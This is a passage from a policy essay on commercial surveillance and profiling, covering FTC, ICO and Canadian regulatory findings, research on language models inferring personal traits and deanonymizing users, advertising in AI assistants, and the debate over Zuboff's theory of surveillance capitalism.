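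"Every other facet" overstates the findings, since a few of the nine reported collecting no demographic information. Staff also don't say what turns collection into surveillance. Under the FTC's 2022 definition they didn't need to, because any collection of consumer data qualified. But they explain in a footnote that "privacy" concerns surveillance, collection, use and inference that are unknown, unexpected or unwanted, and over which people have little control. This suggests they object to watching that people don't know about or can't stop.

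An FTC official gave reporters a different explanation, according to AdExchanger's *FTC Denounces Social Media And Video Streaming Platforms For ‘Privacy-Invasive’ Data Practices*. The official blamed product features less than behavioural advertising, which rewards companies for collecting as much data as they can. This explains why a company would watch people, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a given practice is surveillance, because a subscription service that sold no advertisements could still log everything.

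### What the commissioners disputed

All five commissioners voted to publish the report (law firm Venable, *Amid Pushback, the FTC Issues Anticipated Report on Data Practices*, 2024), but the two Republicans dissented from parts of it. Their statements make it easier to see which findings both parties accepted.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted the report's account of data collection. He called the practice "online commercial surveillance", though the word "surveillance" is contested, and hoped the report would make Americans more aware of it. He also agreed that many adults can't realistically avoid these services, and that the companies would probably get much of their data even if they did.

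The disagreement was about advertising. Staff had written that advertisements targeted on sensitive traits could be extremely harmful, for example when a pregnant woman sees baby products before she has told her family. Ferguson replied that the law doesn't normally compensate people for this kind of distress. He argued that someone with an eating disorder can't sue over a billboard for a diet plan, and that it is hard to say why an online advertisement for the same plan should be different.

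Ferguson would instead regulate "one step earlier in the supply chain", where companies collect, combine, sell and keep the data. Khan (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, answered that limits on collection conflict with the companies' business incentives. Ferguson partly concedes this in a footnote, where he warns that limiting collection to what a service needs would essentially eliminate targeted advertising. Defending targeted advertising while restricting data collection is therefore difficult, unless the restriction is fairly mild.

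In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) worried that companies would treat staff's recommendations as orders because the preface came from an official who can decide which cases to bring. She also thought that vague advice about testing algorithms for bias and harm could lead platforms to suppress controversial speech. But she praised the descriptive findings because they came from the companies themselves, and she thought that passing off de-identified data as deleted deserved more scrutiny.

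### How the advertising industry replied

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2024) called the report "sensationalist" and said that it put "theoretical harms" above the benefits of free services and cheap advertising for small businesses. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), which represents publishers and advertising firms, objected to the phrase "mass commercial surveillance". Its chief executive, David Cohen, said that consumers understand and welcome the exchange of data for free content (IAB, 2024). He also wanted Congress rather than a federal agency to strike the balance, according to MediaPost's *FTC Blasts 'Commercial Surveillance Ecosystem,' Calls For New Laws*. IAB (2025) later complained that the report gave no detail on how consumers suffered.

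The complaint about harm is partly fair, because staff documented practices in detail but mostly described injuries as things that could happen. It doesn't rebut the charge of surveillance, however, since most definitions of surveillance don't require anyone to be harmed.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues in *The FTC's Social Media Data Practices Report Is a House of Cards* (2024) that there is a clear distinction between surveillance and giving data to an algorithm that produces personalized results. It adds that platforms generally don't hand the data itself to advertisers, which Amnesty had also accepted. This is a reasonable defence of a feed that learns from its own users, but a much weaker one for the purchased income data and uploaded customer lists, which brokers and advertisers send to the platform and which often concern people who never asked for personalized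 results.

ITIF also cites a survey in which only one in four Americans wanted services such as Facebook and Google to collect less data if that meant a monthly fee. This is good evidence that people don't want to pay. British regulators had already asked the separate question of whether people accept the tracking.

### The British inquiry into advertising auctions

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published its *Update Report into Adtech and Real Time Bidding* in June 2019. The ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom had commissioned a survey in which 63 percent of people found it acceptable for websites to show advertisements in return for free content. The figure fell to 36 percent after respondents received an explanation of how the advertising technology worked. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with Cohen's claim that consumers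 already understand the exchange, although an explanation can be slanted.

The ICO could compel information and impose audits, but it based this report mostly on meetings, industry submissions and its own research. It found that thousands of organizations were processing billions of bid requests in the UK each week, and that a single request could pass a detailed profile to hundreds of them. It concluded that much of this was unlawful because companies were setting cookies without valid consent and handling sensitive data, such as health information, without the explicit consent the law requires.

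The ICO did not order anyone to stop, despite the scale of the illegality it had found. It gave the industry six months to improve, paused the investigation in May 2020 because of the pandemic, and resumed it in January 2021, when it promised audits. In November 2021 it published an opinion on the standards that new advertising technology should meet. The report is therefore more useful as a description of the auction system in 2019 than as an example of enforcement.

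### Location brokers

The FTC has gone further against companies that sell location data, bringing cases and obtaining binding orders. The figures below come from its complaints, which partly quote the brokers' own marketing.

| Broker | Alleged scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X-Mode | More than 10 billion location points a day | Final order, April 2024 |
| Kochava | About 35 million active devices a day | Lawsuit; a judge refused to dismiss it in February 2024 |
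| Gravy Analytics | More than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices | Final order, January 2025 |
| Mobilewalla | More than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with locations, 2018 to mid-2020 | Final order, January 2025 |

The three orders restrict the sale of data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. Gravy's makes an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses, which matters when governments are customers. Mobilewalla's also bars the company from collecting data in advertising auctions except to take part in them, which addresses the practice of keeping data from auctions that a bidder lost. None of the orders imposed a fine. All three companies settled, so no court tested the allegations.

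Kochava fought the FTC's case, and a federal court in Idaho let it proceed on two kinds of alleged harm. One was the increased risk that buyers of the data would expose people to stigma, discrimination, violence or distress. The other was the invasion of privacy itself, even without further consequences. The second matters more for profiling generally, because it would let a regulator act before anyone had misused the data. But the judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough.

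### Prices chosen from a profile

A profile can also affect what a person pays. In July 2024 the FTC sent orders to eight firms that supply or advise on pricing technology. FTC (2025) reports staff's first findings, based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey. Together the six worked with at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothing shops and sellers of building supplies.

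The tools grouped under the title's term "surveillance pricing" varied a good deal. Some used total sales of goods such as eggs to set one price for a whole group of stores. Others tracked what a shopper clicked on, how far they scrolled and whether they left something in the basket to decide which discount to offer. Still others reordered the products on the page, which is the same operation as ranking a feed. For example, a shop could charge everyone the same price for each thermometer but show new parents the expensive ones first.

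Several suppliers claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent or margins by 1 to 4 percent. These are sales claims, and they don't show that any customer paid more because of their profile. If an item costs a shop $7 and sells for $10, the margin is 30 percent. The shop can raise that to about 32 percent by charging $10.30, or by cutting its costs to $6.80 and keeping the price at $10.

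FTC staff illustrated the risks with invented cases, such as a company that markets stress-relief supplements to homeowners during a flood. Some suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. According to the FTC, the commission split 3–2 over publication. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to releasing hypothetical cases instead of "robust factual findings". That criticism is largely right about prices. Staff had good documentary evidence of what the tools could do, but they said that the effects needed more study.

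The next inquiry may fill the gap because it covers companies that charge the customer. On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to explain their use of personalized pricing. Two months earlier it had proposed a policy under which companies could face charges for secretly varying prices by what they think each customer will pay, as ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026) reports. The legal theory is that hiding the use of personal data may be an unfair or deceptive practice, according to Hong's *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’* (2026). The FTC says it can't ban personalized pricing under its current authority, TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026) notes, so a company that disclosed the practice could presumably continue.

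### Canada and TikTok

The privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings on TikTok in September 2025. They could compel documents and testimony and, unlike the FTC's staff, could name the company they were describing. TikTok had about 14 million monthly users in Canada. It barred children under 13 (under 14 in Quebec) but was removing about 500,000 underage Canadian accounts a year, and the commissioners thought many more had probably gone undetected.

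TikTok profiled these children as it did everyone else, to choose videos and advertisements. The commissioners held that TikTok had no legitimate need for the children's data, so consent could not have made the collection lawful. They also found that TikTok hadn't obtained valid consent from teenagers and adults, because it poorly explained its practices, including its use of face and voice analysis to estimate users' age and gender.

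The company could therefore estimate ages for its own purposes while failing to keep young children out. The FTC had noticed a similar contradiction in 2024, when companies that inferred users' ages said they had no child users. Ferguson doubted that a statistical guess counts as the "actual knowledge" that triggers the American children's privacy law. The Canadian commissioners didn't have to settle that question, because the test under their law is whether the company's purpose was appropriate.

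TikTok disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to strengthen its age checks, explain its data use more clearly and stop advertisers from targeting under-18s except by broad categories such as language and approximate location. The commissioners classed the complaint as well founded and conditionally resolved, and imposed no fine. The changes limit some uses of the profile, but adults' feeds still depend on recording what they watch.

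### Does the record amount to surveillance?

The regulators' best evidence concerns how companies collect, keep and share data. In the American studies, it comes from the companies' own answers and documents, and the companies had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were. Even the commissioners who disliked the FTC's conclusions accepted most of this evidence. But FTC staff relied on what the nine companies reported and didn't inspect their databases. They also didn't establish how often employees looked up individual users, which matters to anyone who thinks surveillance requires a human watcher.

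Calling all these practices surveillance is a further claim, which the evidence supports better for some than for others. The case is strongest for location brokers, whose customers could buy a record of where a particular phone had been. It is also fairly strong for platforms that collected data on people who had never joined. For a service that ranks videos by what its own users watched, the FTC's findings show a lot of recording but little control, so whether it counts as surveillance depends on the definition used.

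In January 2025, FTC staff were studying "surveillance pricing", and by October 2026 the agency was investigating "personalized pricing". The term changed, but the concern in both cases was that companies use personal data to decide what each customer pays.

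## What does AI add to a commercial profile?

The nine companies that answered the FTC were describing 2019 and 2020, when profiles came mostly from clicks, purchases and data bought from brokers. Language models can also use what people write. A company can use them to infer traits that a user never stated, connect accounts that the user kept apart, and ask questions about the resulting profile in plain English. AI assistants also give companies much more text to analyze.

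### Traits that nobody stated

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an assistant's memory, which holds facts the user supplied, from inference, which goes beyond them. In the paper's example, a woman asks ChatGPT to help with a short email requesting sick leave. The system can store the request as a fact, and it can also guess her position at work, how she gets on with her manager, and something about her health.

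In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues ran the first broad test of how well language models infer personal traits from text. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, read them by hand, and recorded up to eight traits per person, including age, income and place of birth. Nine models then guessed the same traits from the comments alone. The best, GPT-4, was right 85.5 percent of the time on its first guess and 95.2 percent within three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and worst on income (62.5 percent). In one illustration, a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre.

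GPT-4 could still infer location with about 55 percent accuracy after commercial software had removed every place name it could detect, down from about 86 percent before. The researchers spent roughly 112 hours labelling the profiles and estimated that a model does this work 240 times faster, in about half an hour.

The researchers in this test used their own judgments as the correct answers and scored only the traits they felt fairly sure about. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about people who had left clues. Its accuracy on people who leave few clues could be much lower.

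Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, instead started with people whose traits were already known, using 240 profiles from a US government health survey. They had one language model play each person in a mental health chat with another model. They instructed the model playing the person to keep personal details private and deflect sensitive questions. A separate model then read only the conversation and tried to reconstruct 21 traits.

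It could recover 33 to 41 percent of each profile. When it inferred a trait, its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3 percent of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health trait, as expected in chats about mental health, but 45 percent exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. Short conversations were not clearly safer than long ones. The main weakness is that no real patient took part. A model playing a patient may disclose information in ways a person wouldn't, although the chats disclosed about as much overall as real counselling transcripts did.

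People don't always object to such inferences. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories, and the users reacted with more curiosity than distress. Most found at least one inference uncomfortable, and they were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the assistant's provider doing so. People willing to share their chat history with researchers are probably more relaxed about privacy than average, so the difference in comfort between advertisers and the provider may be more informative than the overall level of comfort.

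### Accounts that a person kept apart

Brokers and advertisers usually join records through a shared identifier. Language models can sometimes do without one, by comparing what people write.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each user. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, so about 90 percent of the names it gave were right. It mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

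In a larger experiment, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among some 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, the AI system found 45.1 percent of the true matches. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 percent.

These users were easier to find than most, since they had already published the link and may never have tried to hide. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match each user across them. With 99 percent of matches correct, they matched only 2.8 percent of users. Success depended heavily on how much a person had written. With 90 percent of matches correct, the system matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned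 at least ten. The long history that improves a feed therefore also seems to make a person easier to identify.

The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly, though nobody could fully verify the matches. The paper warns that companies could link anonymous forum posts to customer profiles. Its experiments show that this can be done cheaply, but not that any company does it.

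### Questions in plain English

Reading a recommender system's records takes technical skill, but a language model makes this much easier. Monteiro and colleagues built software that turns an exported ChatGPT history into short statements about the user, each with a confidence score and links to the messages behind it. One example is "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", with 78 percent confidence. They built the tool so that people could inspect their own profiles, but anyone else with the history could run similar software on it.

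A company's employee could also start with a trait and look for people, for example by asking which users seem to be getting divorced. That is the direction of search that Clarke considers typical of mass surveillance. A company with a ready-made "divorce support" category could already answer this particular question, but somebody had to create the category first. With a language model and a store of old conversations, nobody needs to decide in advance what the company might later want to know. (Whether the software's reading already counts as watching is a separate dispute.)

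The evidence on search is less direct than the evidence on inference and re-identification. The experiments tested particular traits and matches, and none measured how well a company's staff could search millions of histories with open-ended questions.

### What assistants collect

Many assistants now keep a long-term memory. ChatGPT can save facts about a user and refer back to recent chats, so people don't have to explain their diet or job every time. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, point out that people forget most conversations, while software keeps them unless somebody designs it to delete them. They imagine a customer who disputes a refused loan, and a company that responds by quoting old chats the customer has no record of. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how often anything like this happens.

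Assistants can also connect to email, calendars and files. In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photos, and YouTube and search history. These connections bring in data about other people, since others write most of what is in an inbox. *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that security researchers found that Meta's Muse app extracted information about users' personal contacts. Like the non-users in the FTC's study, those contacts had no obvious chance to refuse.

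When an assistant uses an outside tool, such as a booking service, the tool's operator receives a record of the request. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) examines whether these records could be used to build a lasting profile of the user, even though the operator never sees the conversation.

### Advertisements chosen from conversations

Meta has used conversations with its Meta AI assistant to target ads since 16 December 2025, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). Proton sells a rival assistant, but a working group at Japan's communications ministry has since reported the same practice for users aged 18 and over, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026).

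Third-party tracking can also affect the answers Meta's assistant gives. In June 2026 Meta announced that it would use people's activity with other businesses, which it had previously used for advertising, to personalize their feeds and the assistant's replies. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that users can turn off this personalization, but that Meta will still collect the data.

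OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ads appear only on the Free and Go plans. When testing began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) described matching ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a custom language model now interprets what the user wants over several turns.

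According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can turn personalization off. ChatGPT then chooses advertisements from the current chat and basic context such as general location and language. Personalized advertisements were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI would ask for consent before personalizing advertisements at all, which doesn't quite fit the February description. The default may depend on when and where a user first received advertisements.

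OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and withholds chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations and IP addresses. If it keeps to this, a ChatGPT advertisement exposes a user to far fewer companies than an open auction does. But *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that advertisers can use firms such as LiveRamp to send OpenAI data about what customers went on to do. One of OpenAI's partners for measuring which advertisements led to sales is Kochava, the company that the FTC sued over location data, though measuring sales is a different business from selling data on people's movements. OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which people can chat with after clicking an advertisement, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The advertiser sees what users write in these chats.

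Some of OpenAI's safeguards depend on inference. The company doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health or politics, so its software has to recognize those conversations. To avoid advertising to children, it predicts users' ages from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. A rule against all inference would prohibit these safeguards too.

The Japanese working group also examined Google. Permission to read email to answer a question isn't permission to use it for targeted advertising, and Personal Intelligence alone doesn't show that Google uses Gemini chats for advertising.

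### Why most of the people flagged don't have the trait

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, and 2 percent of them have a sensitive trait, such as an illness. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the people who have the trait (its sensitivity) and leaves out 90 percent of the people who don't (its specificity).

| | Have the trait | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 98,000 | 116,000 |
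| Not flagged | 2,000 | 882,000 | 884,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 116,000 people flagged, 18,000 (15.5 percent) have the trait. The classifier wrongly flags only a tenth of the people without the trait, but they outnumber the people who have it 49 to 1.

This could be a good classifier for ranking articles. A flagged user is almost eight times as likely as the average user to have the illness, so moving an article about it up every flagged user's feed would reach 18,000 of the 20,000 people who might want it. The other 98,000 flagged users would see one irrelevant headline and scroll past, and the service could learn from that.

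An investigator using the same list would wrongly suspect more than five people for each one correctly flagged. Spending ten minutes checking each person would take over 19,000 hours, so the investigator would be strongly tempted to act on the flags without checking them. A person wrongly flagged might lose a job or face questioning without learning why, and would have no chance to correct the record. Correct flags can also cause harm, and the 18,000 on this list may do the most damage if the trait is an illness that people hide or a religion that a government persecutes.

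Ranking can cause harm too. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) describes "behavioral leakage", in which other people learn something private from the recommendations a system displays. A recommended article about an illness, seen on a shared screen, could harm the user whether or not the system guessed correctly that they were ill.

A better classifier helps, but a rarer trait can cancel out the improvement. With 99 percent specificity, the service would flag 27,800 people, and about 65 percent of them would have the trait. If only 100 people in the million had the trait, the original classifier would flag 90 of them along with 99,990 others.

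This is also why the accuracy figures from experiments don't transfer directly to a whole population. Wang and colleagues deliberately drew a third of their profiles from people in serious psychological distress, a much larger share than a normal service would have. Lermen and colleagues did examine rarity, and calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could identify at least 9 percent of the accounts that had one while keeping 90 percent of its answers correct. That would require a false match for only about one in a million of the accounts without a match. They tested 5,000 such accounts, too few to measure a rate that low, so the estimate is best treated as an extrapolation.

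### Personalizing with less exposure

Personalization has benefits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over unpersonalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. But a system can use personal data without a company collecting all of it.

One option is to keep the profile on the user's phone. In the earlier example of a feed about cooking, football and politics, the server doesn't need the user's three numbers. It could send the same 500 posts, with their vectors, to every phone in the region, and each phone could calculate the matches and rank the posts. The company could tell that the phone had downloaded the batch, but not which post came first. It would learn more about the user's interests if the phone had to request each video separately or report clicks to improve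 the model. This approach probably suits a simple feed better than a large assistant, which may need more computing power than a phone has.

Another option is to limit what the system remembers. With personalization off, ChatGPT can still advertise a tent to someone planning a camping trip, without using their questions about debt from last month. Dorri and Zwick recommend "forgetting-by-design", such as automatic deletion after a set time, and keeping what a system learns in one part of a person's life out of the others. These limits reduce what a company or an intruder can look up later. They do less to prevent inference during the chat itself, since Wang and colleagues recovered more than a third of some profiles from a single conversation.

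Companies can also share totals instead of individual records, as OpenAI does with advertisers. Totals protect people poorly when groups are small. If an advertisement runs in one village and gets one click, followed by one order, the advertiser can easily tell who clicked. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise, so that one person's data barely changes the result. Salha-Galvan and Xu caution that this guarantee usually covers only one model or one stage of processing. A model trained this way could still reveal a medical appointment that the assistant had just read in the user's calendar.

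One proposal is to ask whether a system needs a piece of information for its task. A travel assistant needs to know the destination and the traveller's preferences, but not their unrelated medical history. Under this proposal, inference isn't a violation in itself. The objection is mainly to a system that infers sensitive facts the task doesn't require, especially if it then keeps them or uses them elsewhere. A company could infer that somebody wants a quiet hotel and delete that inference after the booking. Keeping a note that the person seems anxious, and using it next month to choose advertisements, would be much harder to justify.

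## Is personalization part of a surveillance economy?

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that companies across much of the internet began by recording behaviour to improve their services, then discovered they could earn far more from the data those services didn't need. A hotel preference that resurfaces in next month's advertisements is a small example. If she is right, personalization belongs to a surveillance economy even where a particular feed seems harmless, because the recording pays for the service. Her critics mostly accept that companies collect a great deal of data, but they disagree about what drives the collection, how much harm it does, and who suffers it.

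### How Google found a use for its spare data

Zuboff's main example is Google. Besides the words typed, each search left a record of spelling, punctuation, click patterns and the time spent on each result. At first Google used all of this data for its users' benefit, to improve search results and build tools such as spell checking and translation. Zuboff calls this the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle".

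The cycle improved the search engine but earned almost nothing. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had written in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. After the dot-com crash of April 2000 frightened their investors, the founders told Google's seven-person advertising team to bring in more money. Google had been matching advertisements to the keywords in a search, and it now began using its logs to match them to individual users. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.5 billion in 2004.

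Zuboff attributes this growth to the logs. They probably account for much of it, but the figures don't isolate their effect, since Google was also gaining users quickly and had adapted its ranked advertisements from a rival, Overture.

### The argument step by step

Zuboff's theory starts with behavioural surplus, her term for data about behaviour that a company uses for something other than improving the service. Software turns this surplus into "prediction products", which estimate what a person will do. The simplest example is an estimate of how likely someone is to click on an advertisement.

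Companies then sell the predictions to other businesses in what Zuboff calls "behavioral futures markets". The phrase is a little misleading, because an advertiser usually buys a chance to reach likely customers and never sees the predictions. But it makes clear that the businesses are paying, so on this account a person who searches for a sofa isn't Google's customer. Zuboff also rejects the popular saying that users are the product, and compares them to the source of a raw material.

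The last step in Zuboff's argument is that companies competing to sell predictions want more data and more kinds of it, such as voices and emotions. Eventually they find that behaviour is easiest to predict when they can influence it, and the goal becomes, in her words, "to automate us". Her examples include Pokémon Go, a phone game that led players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

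Each step in the theory needs its own evidence. A company could collect surplus data and sell access to likely buyers without being any good at changing what people want. Most of the theory would then hold, except for its most alarming part.

An earlier version of the theory covered more than advertising. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) drew on two articles by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who listed four uses for computer records of transactions: analysing data, monitoring contracts, personalizing services and running continuous experiments. One of Varian's examples was a lender that remotely stops a car from starting after the borrower misses payments. Zuboff describes Google as "formally indifferent" to what its users say or do, as long as it can record them. A secret police force, by contrast, cares a great deal about what people say.

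The origin of the term "surveillance capitalism" is disputed. Foster and McChesney (2014) used it as the title of an article in the socialist magazine Monthly Review, and Monthly Review (2018) said that the article had coined the term. Zuboff's use also dates from 2014. The two accounts of surveillance capitalism differ over the role of government. Foster and McChesney begin with the Second World War, when military orders lifted the American economy out of the Depression, and their subtitle names the military-industrial complex. In Zuboff's account, a private company invented the system, and intelligence agencies encouraged it after the attacks of September 2001 because they wanted similar abilities.

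### Where Zuboff draws the line

Zuboff considers it ordinary capitalism when a company collects behavioural data "with permission and solely as a means to product or service improvement". In 2019 she thought Apple mostly kept within this limit, but that Amazon was going beyond it with its new emphasis on personalized services and income from other companies.

An outsider would find both parts of the rule hard to apply. Zuboff herself doubts that clicking "agree" gives meaningful permission. She cites two University of London scholars who studied the Nest thermostat and the devices and apps that connect to it. They concluded that a careful buyer of one thermostat would have to review nearly a thousand contracts.

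"Solely" is even harder to check, because an outsider would have to know every use of the data. Even the FTC couldn't get a complete list of data recipients from the companies it questioned. A company that advertises its own targeting tools has already admitted to using data for something else, so an outsider can use the rule to identify some surveillance capitalists from public documents, but can hardly ever use it to clear a company.

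The word "improvement" is also ambiguous. Suppose two video services make the same change to their ranking software, which raises the average user's viewing time from 30 to 40 minutes a day. One service charges a subscription fee. The other is free and shows everybody the same advertisement every ten minutes, so it can now sell one more advertisement per user per day. Both used their data only to rank videos. Users of the free service may well like the new ranking, but the company had a reason to make the change whether or not they liked it. Zuboff's rule doesn't settle whether the free service was improving its product or harvesting a surplus.

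The rule can give uncertain results, as Apple's case shows. In 2022, Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* listed Apple among the "surveillance capitalist giants", along with Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. She had warned earlier that Apple might change, but an outsider couldn't tell from the rule alone when it had.

### Is this just capitalism?

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, thinks Zuboff has mistaken ordinary business for a new economic order. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, Morozov (2019) traces her disappointment to her earlier hopes, noting that as late as 2009 she was praising Amazon, eBay and Apple for giving people what they wanted on their own terms. In *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas finds a similar pattern in an earlier book by Zuboff and James Maxmin, in which consumers' desires come first and clever entrepreneurs work out how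 to meet them.

Morozov offers a simpler explanation, which cristobalrn (2021) sets out in a Spanish summary of the essay. Technology companies, like other companies, want long-term profit. They try to outgrow their competitors, push costs onto other people and use political influence, and they collect data where it helps. Uber lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept funding its expansion, and a plan to beat its rivals explains this much better than a desire for data does. Amazon used records from its Kindle e-reader both to recommend books and to sell advertising, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of Zuboff's line.

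He also finds part of the theory circular. Zuboff says companies extract data because surveillance capitalism requires it, but the evidence for that requirement is that companies extract data.

Zuboff's partial answer is that competition and the pursuit of profit still operate, but now within a new system with its own rules. This makes the two accounts compatible but leaves little for the new rules to explain. To show that the rules matter, she would need examples of companies that kept extracting data even though another business would have been more profitable.

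OpenAI sold ChatGPT subscriptions for years before it tested advertisements in 2026, but this history doesn't settle the question. Morozov could say that the company took whatever revenue was available. Zuboff could point to Google, which also began with a product people liked and turned to advertising when it needed more money.

Morozov also points out that the kind of capitalism Zuboff admires monitors people too, since a company can't personalize a service without data. She mainly objects to the attempt to change behaviour afterwards, so Morozov thinks the name "surveillance capitalism" should be replaced by one that refers to behaviour modification. This seems largely right. A company that recorded everything its users did, with their permission and only to improve the service, would pass Zuboff's test but still be carrying out surveillance under Lyon's definition. Her theory is therefore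 more useful for telling two business models apart than for deciding what counts as surveillance.

Even if Morozov is right and Mobilewalla sold location histories for ordinary capitalist reasons, this was still surveillance, because its clients could find out where a particular phone had been.

### Monopoly or mind control?

The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm about the big technology companies but thinks she believes too much of their advertising. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argues that the companies' power comes from monopoly. Boing Boing (2020) introduced the book as an answer to the idea that these companies can use AI to brainwash people. According to the bookshop Red Emma's, Doctorow holds that Facebook and Google have no "mind-control rays" and make money by, for example, helping people who already want to join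 an extremist group find each other.

Doctorow gives the example of Snapchat. Facebook owned an app called Onavo that recorded how people used other apps on their phones, so Facebook could watch Snapchat's growth and respond to it. The data helped Facebook defend its position, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. Once a company has few rivals, users who dislike being recorded have few alternatives.

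Zuboff had answered the case for breaking up the companies a year earlier. She wrote that splitting Google or Facebook could produce more surveillance capitalists, and that it makes little difference whether two companies or fifty share the advertising market. The advertising auctions support her argument. Google alone let thousands of companies receive the data, by ICCL's count, and several location brokers were competing to sell similar records. This competition did little for the people the data described, probably because they weren't the customers. Doctorow's remedy would work better for a social network, where users could leave for a rival that collected less, than for a broker they have never heard of.

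His doubts about persuasion are a separate matter that depends on experiments. If he is right that profiling mostly finds people who were already likely to buy or join something, Zuboff's claims about behaviour modification would be much weaker. But Clarke considers finding the members of a class the usual purpose of mass surveillance, so profiling would fit that definition rather well. A company that can't persuade anyone to become an extremist may still be able to produce a list of likely extremists that a government might want.

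### Is it a fair exchange?

The philosopher Peter Königs goes further than Doctorow and defends the business model itself. In *In Defense of 'Surveillance Capitalism'* (2024), he argues that critics' worries about targeted advertising, politics, mental health, government surveillance, privacy, social trust and the rule of law are unfounded or exaggerated. He also argues that critics overlook the model's benefits. Billions of people, for example, get search, maps and video without paying.

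Varian had made a narrower version of this argument. People tell their doctors, lawyers and accountants private things because they get something in return, and he thought they would share information with a digital assistant for the same reason. Zuboff replied in 2015 that a doctor who betrays a patient's trust can face professional punishment and legal action, whereas Google was largely free of such constraints. Like Amnesty, she also doubts that people can realistically avoid these services.

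A Pew Research Center survey that Zuboff cites offers some evidence for both sides. It found that 91 percent of American adults thought consumers had lost control of their personal data, but 55 percent were willing to share some information with companies in order to use online services for free. A person can consistently hold both views by accepting the exchange in principle but disliking the terms. A free search engine may be worth a good deal of tracking, but its users can't judge that very well without knowing how much they are tracked.

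Königs's argument, like ITIF's defence of personalization, is stronger for a feed that learns from its own users than for a data broker, which usually gives nothing to the people whose data it sells. Surveillance can be beneficial under Lyon's definition, so someone could accept every benefit Königs describes and still conclude that commercial profiling is a form of surveillance and is worth having.

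### When one person's consent affects another

Varian's argument and much of Zuboff's are about what a company takes from each user and what the user gets back. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen thinks this leaves out a large part of the problem. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company collecting the data from the "horizontal" relations among people whom the data connects. A company values a person's data largely for what it reveals about similar people.

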